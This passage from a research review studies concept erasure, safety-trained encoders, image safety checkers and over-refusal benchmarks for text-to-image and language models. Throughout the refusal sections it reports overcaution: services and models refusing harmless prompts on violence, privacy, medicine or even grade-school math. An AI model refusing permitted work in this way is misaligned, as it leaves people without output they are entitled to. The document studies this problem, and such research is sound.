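|---|---|
| Original | 61.2 |
| After erasing ten ordinary objects together | 60.1 |
| After erasing sexual content | 59.1 |
| After erasing seven unsafe categories | 55.2 |

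Erasing ten things as different as bananas, cats and motorcycles lowered the GenEval score by about one point, while erasing the seven unsafe categories lowered it by six. Broad, loosely defined targets may be harder to remove without wider damage, as one would expect from the geometry of erasure. Differences between training runs could also account for some of the gap. GenEval tests ordinary objects, so it does not measure how erasure affected images of boxing, surgery or war.

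A low rate of unsafe pictures is not enough to show that an erasure method works well. On Z-Image, an ESD-like method cut the rate for the seven categories to 1.3%, compared with 4.1% for OPSD-Erase, but the edited model's GenEval score fell to 14.5. It produced fewer unsafe pictures largely because it had become bad at following prompts of any kind.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on which safe prompt replaces each unsafe one. A poor choice could shift the model toward an "unnatural or biased replacement". For example, if every prompt about nudity were replaced with one for a woman in formal clothes, the model might start to produce such a woman when asked for a life-drawing class.

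Bui and colleagues came closer to measuring harm to people when they found that CLIP scores for "women", "men" and "person" fell after nudity was erased. Those scores do not show whether the edited model could draw a woman swimming, a breastfeeding mother or a patient during an examination. They also cannot show whether erasure affects one gender or ethnic group more than another. SEE includes no people, and the only people in CARE's tests are celebrities and a generic "legislator".

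A direct test would score each of these scenes separately before and after erasing nudity from the model, using the same starting noise and varying the gender and ethnicity in the prompts. Raters would also need to judge the scene itself, because a nudity detector would mark some correct pictures as failures.

### How far results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 carry over

EraseBench and most of the neighbor tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a closely related model, which date from 2022. Newer generators differ in their training data, text encoders and internal design, and the same erasure method can behave very differently in them.

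Li and colleagues ran several older erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for comparison with CeFlune. One of them, UCE, had almost no effect on some targets. When it was used to erase "church", the share of pictures without a church rose only from 33.5% to 35.5%.

ESD had the opposite problem. When it erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average score for how well images matched ordinary captions fell from 25.8 to 25.2. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the same erasure lowered the score from 25.4 to 14.5, so the model had largely stopped following prompts. The researchers had to adapt both methods to the newer model themselves, so a poor adaptation may be partly responsible. Even so, a developer could not safely assume that ESD's side effects would be as modest in a newer model as they were in the older one.

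The two models also differed before any erasure. When Li and colleagues gave both the same prompts for nudity, their detector found no nudity in 25% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 52.5% of those from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The filtering of the newer model's training data probably accounts for some of the difference. An audit that erases nudity from a model trained on many examples of it may be a poor guide to erasure in a model whose training data has already lost many such examples, along with some similar but harmless pictures.

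Z-Image is the most recent model in these tests, and its results cover general ability more thoroughly than neighboring concepts. Zheng and colleagues erased "cat" from it by training the model to draw a dog instead. Cats disappeared from almost every picture, even when the researchers reworded the prompts, and the model's score on GenEval, a test of general ability, fell from 61.2 to 57.5. Neither result shows whether the model can still draw tigers, a concept close to the erased one.

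## Whether safety training of the text encoder preserves harmless meanings

A developer can retrain the text encoder, rather than edit the image generator, so that unsafe meanings never reach the generator. But Park and colleagues found that some harmless phrases about subjects such as surgery and combat sports already lie close to unsafe ones. Training that moves the unsafe phrases may also move these harmless ones unless something keeps them in place.

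### How Safe-CLIP redirects unsafe inputs

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained both of CLIP's encoders in *Safe-CLIP*. They wanted the encoders to ignore the unsafe part of an input and represent the rest as the original CLIP would.

The ViSU dataset starts with captioned photographs from COCO. The language model Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, rewrote each caption to include one of 20 kinds of unsafe content, such as nudity, blood, weapons or suffering. An image generator trained on explicit material then generated pictures from the rewritten captions. The dataset has about 165,000 sets, each containing a safe caption, its photograph, an unsafe caption and its generated picture.

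During training, one copy of CLIP stays frozen and another changes. The loss has four terms:

- Direct redirection pulls each unsafe caption towards the frozen copy's embedding of the matching safe caption, and each unsafe picture towards the matching photograph.
- Contrastive redirection pulls each unsafe caption towards the matching safe photograph and pushes it away from the other photographs in the batch (the group of examples that the program processes together). It does the same for unsafe pictures and safe captions.
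- Direct preservation keeps safe captions and photographs near their own original embeddings.
- Contrastive preservation keeps each safe caption closer to its own photograph than to others.

For a pair of captions, the two direct terms add up to:

loss = −cos(new unsafe caption, old safe caption) − cos(new safe caption, old safe caption)

### One caption through the training

One of the safe captions describes a boy sticking a fork into a stack of pancakes. Llama 2 turned it into a boy stabbing his sleeping mother with a knife. Suppose the unsafe caption starts with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the pancake caption. Before training, the safe caption's similarity to its original embedding is 1, so the loss is −1.5. The loss reaches its minimum of −2 when both captions have the pancake caption's original embedding, and the generator would then draw the pancake scene for either caption.

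The contrastive term works differently. Suppose the batch also contains a photograph of a boy cutting bread, and the stabbing caption has a similarity of 0.20 to the pancake photograph and 0.25 to the bread photograph. The program divides each similarity by a constant τ, here 0.05, and calculates the pancake photograph's share:

exp(0.20/0.05) / (exp(0.20/0.05) + exp(0.25/0.05)) = 0.27

The loss is the negative logarithm of this share, or 1.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.30 and 0.15, the share rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. The bread photograph was a reasonable safe match for the caption, but training pushed the caption away from it.

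The data doesn't mark which words made a caption unsafe, so training may also change the meanings of the harmless words in it. Only the preservation terms counteract this, and they cover only the safe captions. COCO has many pictures of kitchen knives, which should help preserve the ordinary meaning of "knife". It probably has very few pictures of operating theaters, so the harmless meanings of surgical words may be less well preserved.

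In another training pair, closer to medicine, Llama 2 rewrote a caption about white flowers in a vase as a scene of dead bodies and organs in a morgue, so the training teaches the encoder to represent a morgue as a vase of flowers. The encoder might also shift a harmless prompt about a pathologist at work toward flowers, which would be avoidance in the strict sense.

Some of the examples labeled unsafe were also harmless, but Safe-CLIP's training redirects them too. When 20 people checked 1,000 of the sets, they agreed with the unsafe label on 89.6% of the captions that had it and only 73.2% of the pictures that did.

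### Harmless inputs before and after

Safe-CLIP matched harmless captions to photographs better than the original CLIP, probably because it had extra training on COCO captions and the test photographs also came from COCO. Poppi and colleagues used safe captions to search for the matching photographs in a test set of 5,000. The right photograph was among the top ten results 71.6% of the time with CLIP and 81.8% with Safe-CLIP. A version trained without the redirection terms reached 83.7%, so redirection slightly reduced the improvement.

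Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated slightly worse images from ordinary COCO captions when it used Safe-CLIP's text encoder. FID rose from 14.7 to 15.7, and average image-caption similarity fell from 0.266 to 0.259. Friedrich and colleagues found a similarly small drop with the same encoder.

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, found much more damage with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels a picture by choosing the class name with the most similar embedding. They averaged accuracy over 11 datasets, including pets, flowers, cars and human actions:

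| Version of CLIP | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% |
| Trained further on safe examples only | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% |

The second row is a control for the effect of further training on a narrow set of safe examples. That training can explain about 7 of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP lost, and redirection can explain the other 15. However, classification depends on both encoders, so some of the damage may be in the image encoder, which Stable Diffusion does not use.

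### Choosing a closer safe counterpart

SafeR-CLIP is meant to do less damage by moving unsafe inputs a shorter distance. ViSU pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake on a table next to fruit. Yousaf and colleagues instead searched all the safe captions for the one closest to the unsafe caption in the original text encoder. For the gun caption, that was one about a child sitting at a table with some food.

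They also stopped pushing unsafe inputs away from unrelated safe ones. For an unsafe picture, the new contrastive term compares only two captions:

loss = log(1 + exp(similarity to unsafe caption − similarity to safe caption))

The loss falls as the picture moves from the unsafe caption towards the safe one, and a matching term trains the text encoder. Training starts with the most similar pairs and adds harder ones later.

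The same logic applies in concept erasure, where replacing one dog breed with another does less damage than replacing it with the sky. SafeR-CLIP recovered 8 points of accuracy and was about as safe as Safe-CLIP on prompts that often lead to unsafe pictures, with average unsafe scores of 16.0 and 16.1.

The program can still choose safe counterparts only from captions of COCO photographs. The best counterpart for a gory caption might be one about surgery, and training on that pair would also discourage changes to the encoder's embedding of surgery. If the collection has no such caption, the program has to pick one that is less similar in meaning.

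### Which harmless prompts changed

Several of the same researchers later found that SafeR-CLIP's advantage all but disappeared in generated pictures. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put both encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them with TIFA. This benchmark has 4,081 prompts and about six questions per prompt, such as whether an object is present or has the right color. A separate model answers the questions by looking at the picture. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

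| Subject of the questions | Original | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 84.1 | 58.1 | 58.5 |
| Activities | 68.2 | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| Objects | 78.9 | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| Animals | 82.8 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Locations | 89.8 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Materials | 83.7 | 75.2 | 74.6 |
| Overall | 76.3 | 60.1 | 60.7 |

The figures for Safe-CLIP may overstate the damage. Its FID in this study was 33.4, compared with 15.7 in the original paper, and the gap looks too large to come from the smaller sample of pictures alone. The researchers followed the set-up in the SafeR-CLIP paper, which had retrained Safe-CLIP with different settings. The researchers also list a much better caption-match score for Safe-CLIP on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (25.7) than on the closely related 1.4 (22.3). The original models score about 26.5.

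To find out what had gone wrong, they measured how the embeddings of harmless prompts had changed. The first measure is spread, the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. A ratio of new spread to old spread below 1 means that the prompts have bunched together, which makes them harder to tell apart. The second is how many of a prompt's nearest neighbors stay the same:

overlap = neighbors on both lists / neighbors on either list

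If three of a prompt's five nearest neighbors are the same before and after the training, the two lists contain seven different prompts, and the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

They looked most closely at a version of DES, another method that retrains the text encoder, aimed at sexual content. DES slightly improved FID, from 17.2 to 16.2, but its TIFA score was 71.6, almost 5 points below the original. Food scores fell most, by 13 points, and food prompts had also bunched together most, with a spread ratio of 0.68. Across TIFA's 11 categories, losses tended to be larger where spread was lower (correlation of −0.86) and where overlap was lower (−0.90).

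Food is not obviously close in meaning to sex, and Yousaf and colleagues do not establish why it was affected most. The loss looks more like the result of a general blurring of meanings than of avoidance.

The researchers' own method, SAGE, adds two terms to DES. One penalizes any shrinkage in spread, and the other preserves the similarities between neighboring prompts. SAGE raised the TIFA score to 75.4 while keeping the rate of successful attacks at 1.2%, close to DES's 1.0%. That version also targeted only sexual content. When the researchers extended SAGE to violence and illegal activity, with "blood" among the unsafe directions, the average caption match fell to 24.9, compared with 26.5 for the original model. They report no TIFA score for this broader version, which is more likely to affect prompts about surgery or boxing.

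### ShieldCLIP's separate labels

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, tackle the harmless examples that Safe-CLIP redirected by mistake. Their new dataset, ViSUv2, has 195,000 sets of four items based on photographs from COCO and a similar collection, Flickr30k. A language model rewrote each caption around one of 578 harmful concepts, then separately labeled the result as safe or unsafe. Two image classifiers labeled the generated pictures. Training depends on the combination of labels:

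| Generated caption | Generated picture | Share of pairs | What the training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Moves both towards their safe counterparts and keeps them matched to each other |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Holds the picture in place and moves the caption |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Holds the caption in place and moves the picture |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Holds both in place |

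About 17% of the generated captions, or roughly 34,000, therefore count as safe. They are the closest any of these datasets comes to training on neighboring concepts, because the language model was meant to write harmful captions and produced acceptable ones instead. One of them reads "A savage devours the contents of the fridge". Poppi and colleagues also describe a harmless caption about an operating room that leads to a disturbing picture of surgery. Safe-CLIP's training would move the embedding of such a caption, while ShieldCLIP's would leave it in place.

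This protection depends on how accurate the labels are. In a check of 1,000 pairs, the automatic labels matched the majority view of three people for 86% of captions and 81% of pictures. The paper does not report how many of the errors were harmless captions labeled unsafe, the kind that would damage neighboring concepts. The list of 28 harmful categories also includes "mental health issues", a subject with many harmless uses.

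ShieldCLIP was much safer than Safe-CLIP. On prompts that often lead to unsafe pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced harmful ones 38.1% of the time with the original encoder, 21.8% with Safe-CLIP and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP. It also did better on most tests of zero-shot classification:

| Test | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 94.5% | 87.6% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
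| CIFAR-100 (more of the same) | 60.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| SUN-397 (places) | 63.6% | 54.2% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 88.1% | 74.8% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 74.8% | 64.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| Imagenette (ten easy classes) | 99.7% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

Safe-CLIP lost about 7 points on average here, far less than the 22 in the SafeR-CLIP paper. The two papers used mostly different datasets and may have used different versions of the model. Food was again the weakest category for all three.

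ShieldCLIP did slightly worse than Safe-CLIP on ordinary generated pictures, with an FID of 17.8 on COCO captions and an average caption match of 0.255. SafeR-CLIP scored 25.4 and 0.228, which supports the finding that its gentler redirection did not help much with pictures. With more weight on preservation, ShieldCLIP's FID improved to 15.1, but the share of harmful pictures on ShieldCLIP's own test prompts rose from 1.0% to 3.3%.

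These results don't isolate the effect of the separate labels on harmless meanings. When the researchers ignored the labels and treated every generated item as unsafe, the share of harmful pictures rose from 1.0% to 1.8%, so the labels improved safety. But they report no scores on harmless inputs for that version. The comparison with Safe-CLIP doesn't isolate the labels' effect either, because both the training data and the method changed.

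People who compared pictures from ShieldCLIP and three rival methods thought ShieldCLIP preserved the prompt's content better about three-quarters of the time. But they were judging which picture kept the meaning while remaining safe, so the comparison mainly tests how well a method cleans up harmful prompts.

### A test for surgery and boxing

SUN-397 covers 397 kinds of place, including operating rooms, boxing rings and playgrounds, so the published average accuracy is weak evidence about any one of them. If ShieldCLIP had stopped recognizing operating rooms entirely, its average accuracy would have fallen by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, assuming the classes are equally large. Publishing the accuracy for each class would be an easy first check.

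A fuller test would start with matched prompts, such as "a surgeon operating on a patient", "a killer cutting open a victim" and "a chef slicing a tomato". Park and colleagues' 150 safety-adjacent phrases could supply the subjects. Researchers would run each prompt through the original encoder, the safety-trained one and a control trained only on safe examples, then calculate how far the harmless prompt had moved in the same direction as the unsafe one:

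pull = (harmless prompt's movement · unsafe prompt's movement) / ‖unsafe prompt's movement‖²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the killer prompt moves by (−0.8, 0.6), the surgeon prompt by (−0.4, 0.3) and the chef prompt by (−0.05, 0.1). The pull is then 0.5 for the surgeon prompt and 0.1 for the chef prompt. Since the chef prompt shows how much ordinary prompts drift, most of the surgeon prompt's movement would come from its closeness to the killer prompt. If the control encoder showed no such gap between the surgeon and chef prompts, redirection would be the likely cause.

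A high pull would suggest avoidance. If the surgeon prompt instead moved far in another direction and lost most of its old neighbors, that would suggest loss. Either way, the researchers would need to compare finished pictures generated from the same starting noise.

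## What refusals of harmless prompts show about the model

Most people encounter the safety work on image models when they ask for a picture and get an apology, an error message or a black square instead. Refusing a harmless request is the plainest form of avoidance, because the system has treated the request as unsafe. But commercial services surround the image generator with several checks, any of which can block a request, so a refusal alone doesn't show what the generator has learned.

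### Checks before and after the picture

OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 lists the checks around the model. ChatGPT rewrites the user's text into the prompt that DALL·E 3 receives, for example removing the names of public figures, and it can decline to write a prompt at all. Classifiers look for policy violations in the conversation, and blocklists catch particular words and names. Image classifiers then check the finished picture and can block it.

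Safety checks use different information. A blocklist that contains "shoot" would block both "shoot a wedding" and "shoot a man". A language model that processes the whole request can, in principle, tell the two apart. A classifier that checks only the finished picture is unaffected by the wording, but it may block a harmless picture that looks like an unsafe one.

A count of refusals misses cases where the system alters a picture without any visible sign. When DALL·E 3's classifier for nudity and sexual content flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the new picture away from whatever had triggered it. On one test set, the final version of this classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of safe pictures. After such a mistake, the user could receive an altered picture of a harmless scene.

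OpenAI has since given more of this work to language models. According to the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, classifiers screen each request, and then a model trained to reason about policy reviews the inputs and the finished picture. For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI says a language model does the initial policy checks.

Language models can also misjudge harmless requests. In tests for *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts after a safety filter misclassified them as harmful cyber content.

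### Stable Diffusion's checker

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is much simpler, and its code is public. Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, explains how it works. The checker turns each finished picture into a CLIP embedding and compares it with the embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts. For each concept, it calculates:

score = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

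If any score is above zero, the software replaces the picture with a black one. The developers set each concept's threshold by hand. They kept the concepts secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to the model description that DeepInfra reproduces.

The adjustment is normally zero. But the checker also compares the picture with three concepts described as "sensitive" in the commented code of the software library Bumblebee. A match with one of these does not block the picture but raises the adjustment to 0.01, which makes the tests for all 17 unsafe concepts stricter.

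Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to an unsafe concept whose threshold is 0.20. Its score is −0.005, so it passes. If the picture also matches a sensitive concept, its score rises to 0.005 and the checker blocks it, even though its similarity to the unsafe concept is still 0.195.

According to a comment in the code, a higher adjustment makes the filter stronger but may block more harmless pictures. Boykis got a false positive at the normal setting when the checker blocked a picture of dolphins, presumably because the picture's embedding was too close to one of the 17 concepts. Schramowski and colleagues did not use the checker in their experiments because of its "high false positive rate", though they thought it suitable for warning users.

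In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, Stöckl (2022) tested the checker on a much wider range of subjects, using the dictionary definitions of 26,204 nouns as prompts and generating ten pictures for each. The checker blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%. Stöckl gives "System Clock" as an example of a mistake. The nouns included sexual terms, so some of the blocked pictures were probably explicit, and the 1.76% is therefore not a false-positive rate.

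A harmless prompt can also lead to a correct block. In a 2023 interview with Schramowski and a colleague, CVPR Daily gave "Asian woman" as a prompt that might unexpectedly produce a black image. The checker may have misjudged an ordinary portrait, or it may have correctly blocked a nude image, since Stable Diffusion often drew nudity when asked for a "Japanese body". In the second case, the block would reveal an association between Asian women and nudity that the model probably learned from web pictures.

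The same ambiguity affects averages. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), women accounted for 35% of the annotated samples but 52% of those that the checker labeled unsafe. Either a biased checker or more revealing pictures of women could produce that gap. Researchers would need to look at the blacked-out pictures to separate the two.

### How OVERT collected its harmless prompts

OVERT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, was the first large test of over-refusal in text-to-image systems. It has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, including violence, sexual content and privacy.

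The researchers selected harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse, using WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for language models. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn these into requests for pictures and write variations. For instance, a question about books on the social effects of pornography became a request for a scene of a teenager researching the subject in a library. The existing prompts for violence and discrimination were too mild or too odd to cause refusals, so Gemini wrote new ones from instructions and examples. One was a request for a scene from a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger.

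Gemini then removed prompts it labeled harmful. Two of the researchers checked 100 prompts from each category by hand. In every category, they agreed on at least 92.6% of the prompts Gemini had labeled harmless. They also removed near-duplicates.

In the last step, OVERT selected prompts likely to cause refusals. It ran each candidate eight times through Chameleon-7B, an open model that handles both text and images, and kept those the model refused often enough. For sexual content and self-harm, one refusal was enough, whereas prompts about illegal activities had to be refused all eight times. Because OVERT's refusal rates come from prompts selected this way, they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused.

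### What the five systems refused

Cheng and colleagues tested four image models on a sample of 1,800 prompts. They tested DALL·E 3 both through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and in ChatGPT, where they used half as many prompts. An error message, a written refusal or a black picture counted as a refusal. These are the refusal rates:

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
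|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0% | 7.5% | 88.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Public information about organizations | 17.5% | 22.0% | 91.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 9.5% | 5.5% | 47.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% | 11.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 18.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 4.0% |
| Sexual content | 68.0% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| Illegal activities | 48.0% | 42.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 1.5% |
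| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5% | 20.0% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Violence | 32.5% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 86.5% | 1.5% |
| Average | 29.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% | 35.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over the five systems, refusals were most common for illegal activities (48%), sexual content (42%) and violence (34%). The stricter selection probably inflated the figure for illegal activities.

FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about copyright. It relies on a checker that examines finished pictures, and the researchers used its strictest setting. The checker blacked out pictures the generator had already drawn, so these refusals are not evidence that the generator had lost the concept. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also had only an image checker, which looks mainly for sexual content and rarely blocked anything.

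A few of the refusals may have been justified, because even the harmless prompts sometimes led to responses classified as harmful. This happened with 5% to 11% of responses on average, depending on the system, when three vision-language models (which can interpret pictures) voted on whether each picture produced was harmful.

The researchers also gave the systems 1,785 harmful prompts adapted from the harmless ones. They counted a response as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture. Across their results, systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.898. Spearman's measure compares only the order of the results. With n items, and with d as the difference between an item's two ranks, it is:

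1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation for the five systems' overall averages is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70, since the squared rank differences add up to 6. The published figure is higher, probably because it uses separate results for broad groups of categories. Part of the correlation is built in, since a system that refused every prompt, including harmless ones, would score perfectly on safety.

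DALL·E 3 through the API partly escaped the trade-off. It had the second-lowest refusal rate for harmless prompts and the second-highest safety score.

In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. One harmless prompt, for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, was refused, while its harmful counterpart, a realistic scene of smugglers at work, was accepted. Both prompts mention heroin smuggling routes, so a simple keyword rule can't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suspect serious flaws in the safety checks. Prompt selection may also have contributed, because Chameleon had already refused every harmless prompt in this category eight times, while the harmful versions were not tested this way.

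### What rewriting the prompts achieved

The team also had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts in two categories by adding a safe context, such as education, or by replacing sensitive words. People then judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning.

| | Sexual content | Illegal activities |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts that kept their meaning | 66.2% | 44.0% |
| Imagen 3 refusals, before → after | 68.0% → 50.5% | 48.0% → 2.0% |
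| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refusals, before → after | 36.5% → 7.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro refusals, before → after | 62.0% → 41.9% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Refusals fell partly because some rewritten prompts asked for something different, especially for illegal activities, where most of the prompts had changed meaning. Still, rewriting eliminated most of ChatGPT's refusals, which suggests that they depended on the prompt's text. It helped less with FLUX1.1 Pro, whose checker evaluates the image.

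### One generator with different refusal rates

In OVERT, DALL·E 3's refusal rates through two routes differ by 33 points. If both routes used the same image model, this gap is the paper's clearest sign that refusals can reflect the service around a generator.

The results by category support the same conclusion. The two rates were almost equal for sexual content and self-harm, while the two privacy categories accounted for about half the overall gap. The privacy categories include requests for pictures such as a website showing Buckingham Palace's public phone number. Nothing visible in such a picture would obviously lead an image generator to avoid it, but a chat assistant trained to protect personal information might refuse the request.

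According to OpenAI's system card, the API and ChatGPT had different safeguards in some cases. Cheng and colleagues guess that ChatGPT applied stricter filters because it served a broader public. ChatGPT's own refusals are another likely cause. The researchers also began each prompt with an instruction meant to stop DALL·E 3 from rewriting it, and a chat model may have reacted to that instruction differently from the API.

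For GPT-4o image generation, which came out in March 2025, OpenAI published a more direct comparison. It measured the system with its prompt and image checks alone, and then with the chat model's refusals added. The table converts OpenAI's scores into the share of requests that the system wrongly refused and the share that led to unsafe output:

| Test prompts | Wrongly refused, checks only | Wrongly refused, with chat refusals | Unsafe, checks only | Unsafe, with chat refusals |
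|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 5.9% | 14.4% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Written automatically | 10.1% | 17.0% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Based on real-world use | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7.1% | 6.8% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals more than doubled the wrongful refusal rate and reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points. Most of these prompts were attempts to get around the safeguards, which helps explain why the rates are so much higher than in real-world use.

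The effect was especially large for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. Among the human testers' prompts in this group, wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%, while unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. For erotic content, wrongful refusals rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional settings, so the chat model apparently refused many pictures the policy permitted.

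At the launch, OpenAI's head of model behavior wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. It is hard to check how far this has gone because OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report results only for prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and give no rate of wrongful refusals. According to the latest card, the safeguards stopped all but about 1% of those prompts from producing a visible violation, but a system that also refused most requests for medical illustrations could get the same score.

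### Newer image models

The 2026 study *IMPLICIT-Bench* gave image models 1,831 neutral prompts, three times each. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of these requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Most of the requests that produced no image from Nano Banana 2 were about race, religion or professions.

*FVH-Bench* (2026) instead asked for images that look unremarkable but could help someone do harm. Nano Banana 2 refused only 3.0% of these requests and GPT Image 2 refused 5.4%. Eleven current models refused 2.5% on average.

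Nano Banana 2 returned no image about seven times as often in the neutral test as in the harmful one. Its safeguards may react more to sensitive subjects than to how someone could use a picture. But the two tests came from separate studies with different prompts, and some of the missing images may not have been refusals.

Cheng and colleagues mention that in 2024, Google's Gemini image generator reportedly rejected requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups.

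### Medical and artistic requests that break a rule

Some refusals that look like mistakes follow the developer's policy. When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 3, it counted nudity in a medical context among the harmful outputs that violated its content policy. A refusal to illustrate a breast examination might therefore have been intentional. Such a refusal still limits what doctors and teachers can do with the system, but it doesn't show that the system failed to distinguish medical images from pornography.

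OpenAI also made GPT-4o refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Those refusals reflect a copyright and fairness policy, not a harm association.

Other cases involve a deliberate margin for error. At the launch of GPT-4o image generation, OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploaded photorealistic pictures of children. It tuned the classifier that enforced this rule to treat people of uncertain age as children. The classifier recognized only 77.6% of photorealistic adults as adults, and OpenAI warned that it might mistake younger-looking adults for children. As with dataset filters, the mistakes affect cases that resemble the protected group.

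Artistic nudes are harder because policies differ. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* found that two of its three classifiers flagged artworks showing women significantly more often than those showing men. If a service allows artistic nudity but uses such a classifier to check its pictures, it will refuse some pictures that its rules permit.

OVERT and OpenAI's addendum do not report separate refusal rates for surgery, childbirth, breastfeeding or anatomy lessons. Their broad categories can't show whether a service refuses prompts about these subjects often or rarely.

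### Refusals that the model itself has learned

The distinction between generator and service no longer holds when one model both converses and draws, as GPT-4o does. A refusal by the chat model may then come from the same network that would have drawn the picture, although it may have learned to refuse in a separate part of its training.

Cheng and colleagues ran the open model Chameleon-7B to select their prompts, so its refusals of harmless requests apparently came from its own training. But its developers had not released the part that generates pictures, so nobody could compare what it refused with what it could draw.

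The models in *Modal Aphasia* learned to refuse prompts about feet, but they almost never refused a rare expression with the same meaning, so they had apparently learned to react to a word more than to the concept. They accepted safe concepts, which would be stronger evidence against overgeneralization if the test had focused on concepts close to feet, such as shoes, ballet or foot surgery.

Language models can also extend learned refusals to harmless prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a computing question that a safety-trained model may refuse because it resembles a question about killing an animal.

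Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied why models refuse harmless prompts. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but most harmful requests also contain harmless details. A model trained to refuse a request for help breaking into a locked office filing cabinet and stealing documents can also learn to associate offices, cabinets and documents with refusal.

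To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep the rest. The filing cabinet example became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. GPT-4o also wrote three further versions that were progressively less similar. The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 that had previously refused very little, using this loss:

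loss = α × loss on harmful requests answered with refusals + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests answered helpfully

The table shows how often the model refused the harmless versions:

| Harmless version | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful request | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Reworded with the same content | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Up to one detail removed | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
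| Loosely related | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

With α = 1, the model saw only refusals during training, so it could reduce the loss by refusing almost everything. The results for α = 0.2 are more informative. Refusals fell by 26 percentage points as the requests became less similar to the harmful ones, which supports the idea that the model had learned harmless cues. But it still refused 45% of the loosely related requests, so it had also become more cautious in general.

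In another experiment, a model trained with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples refused 96% of grade-school math problems. Similarity to harmful requests can hardly explain that, and no useful commercial assistant behaves this way. When the researchers replaced those examples with 248 harmless ones based on the cues, refusals fell to 1% on the math problems and from almost 100% to 59% on a test of harmless requests that look harmful. The model also became somewhat less safe, as the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

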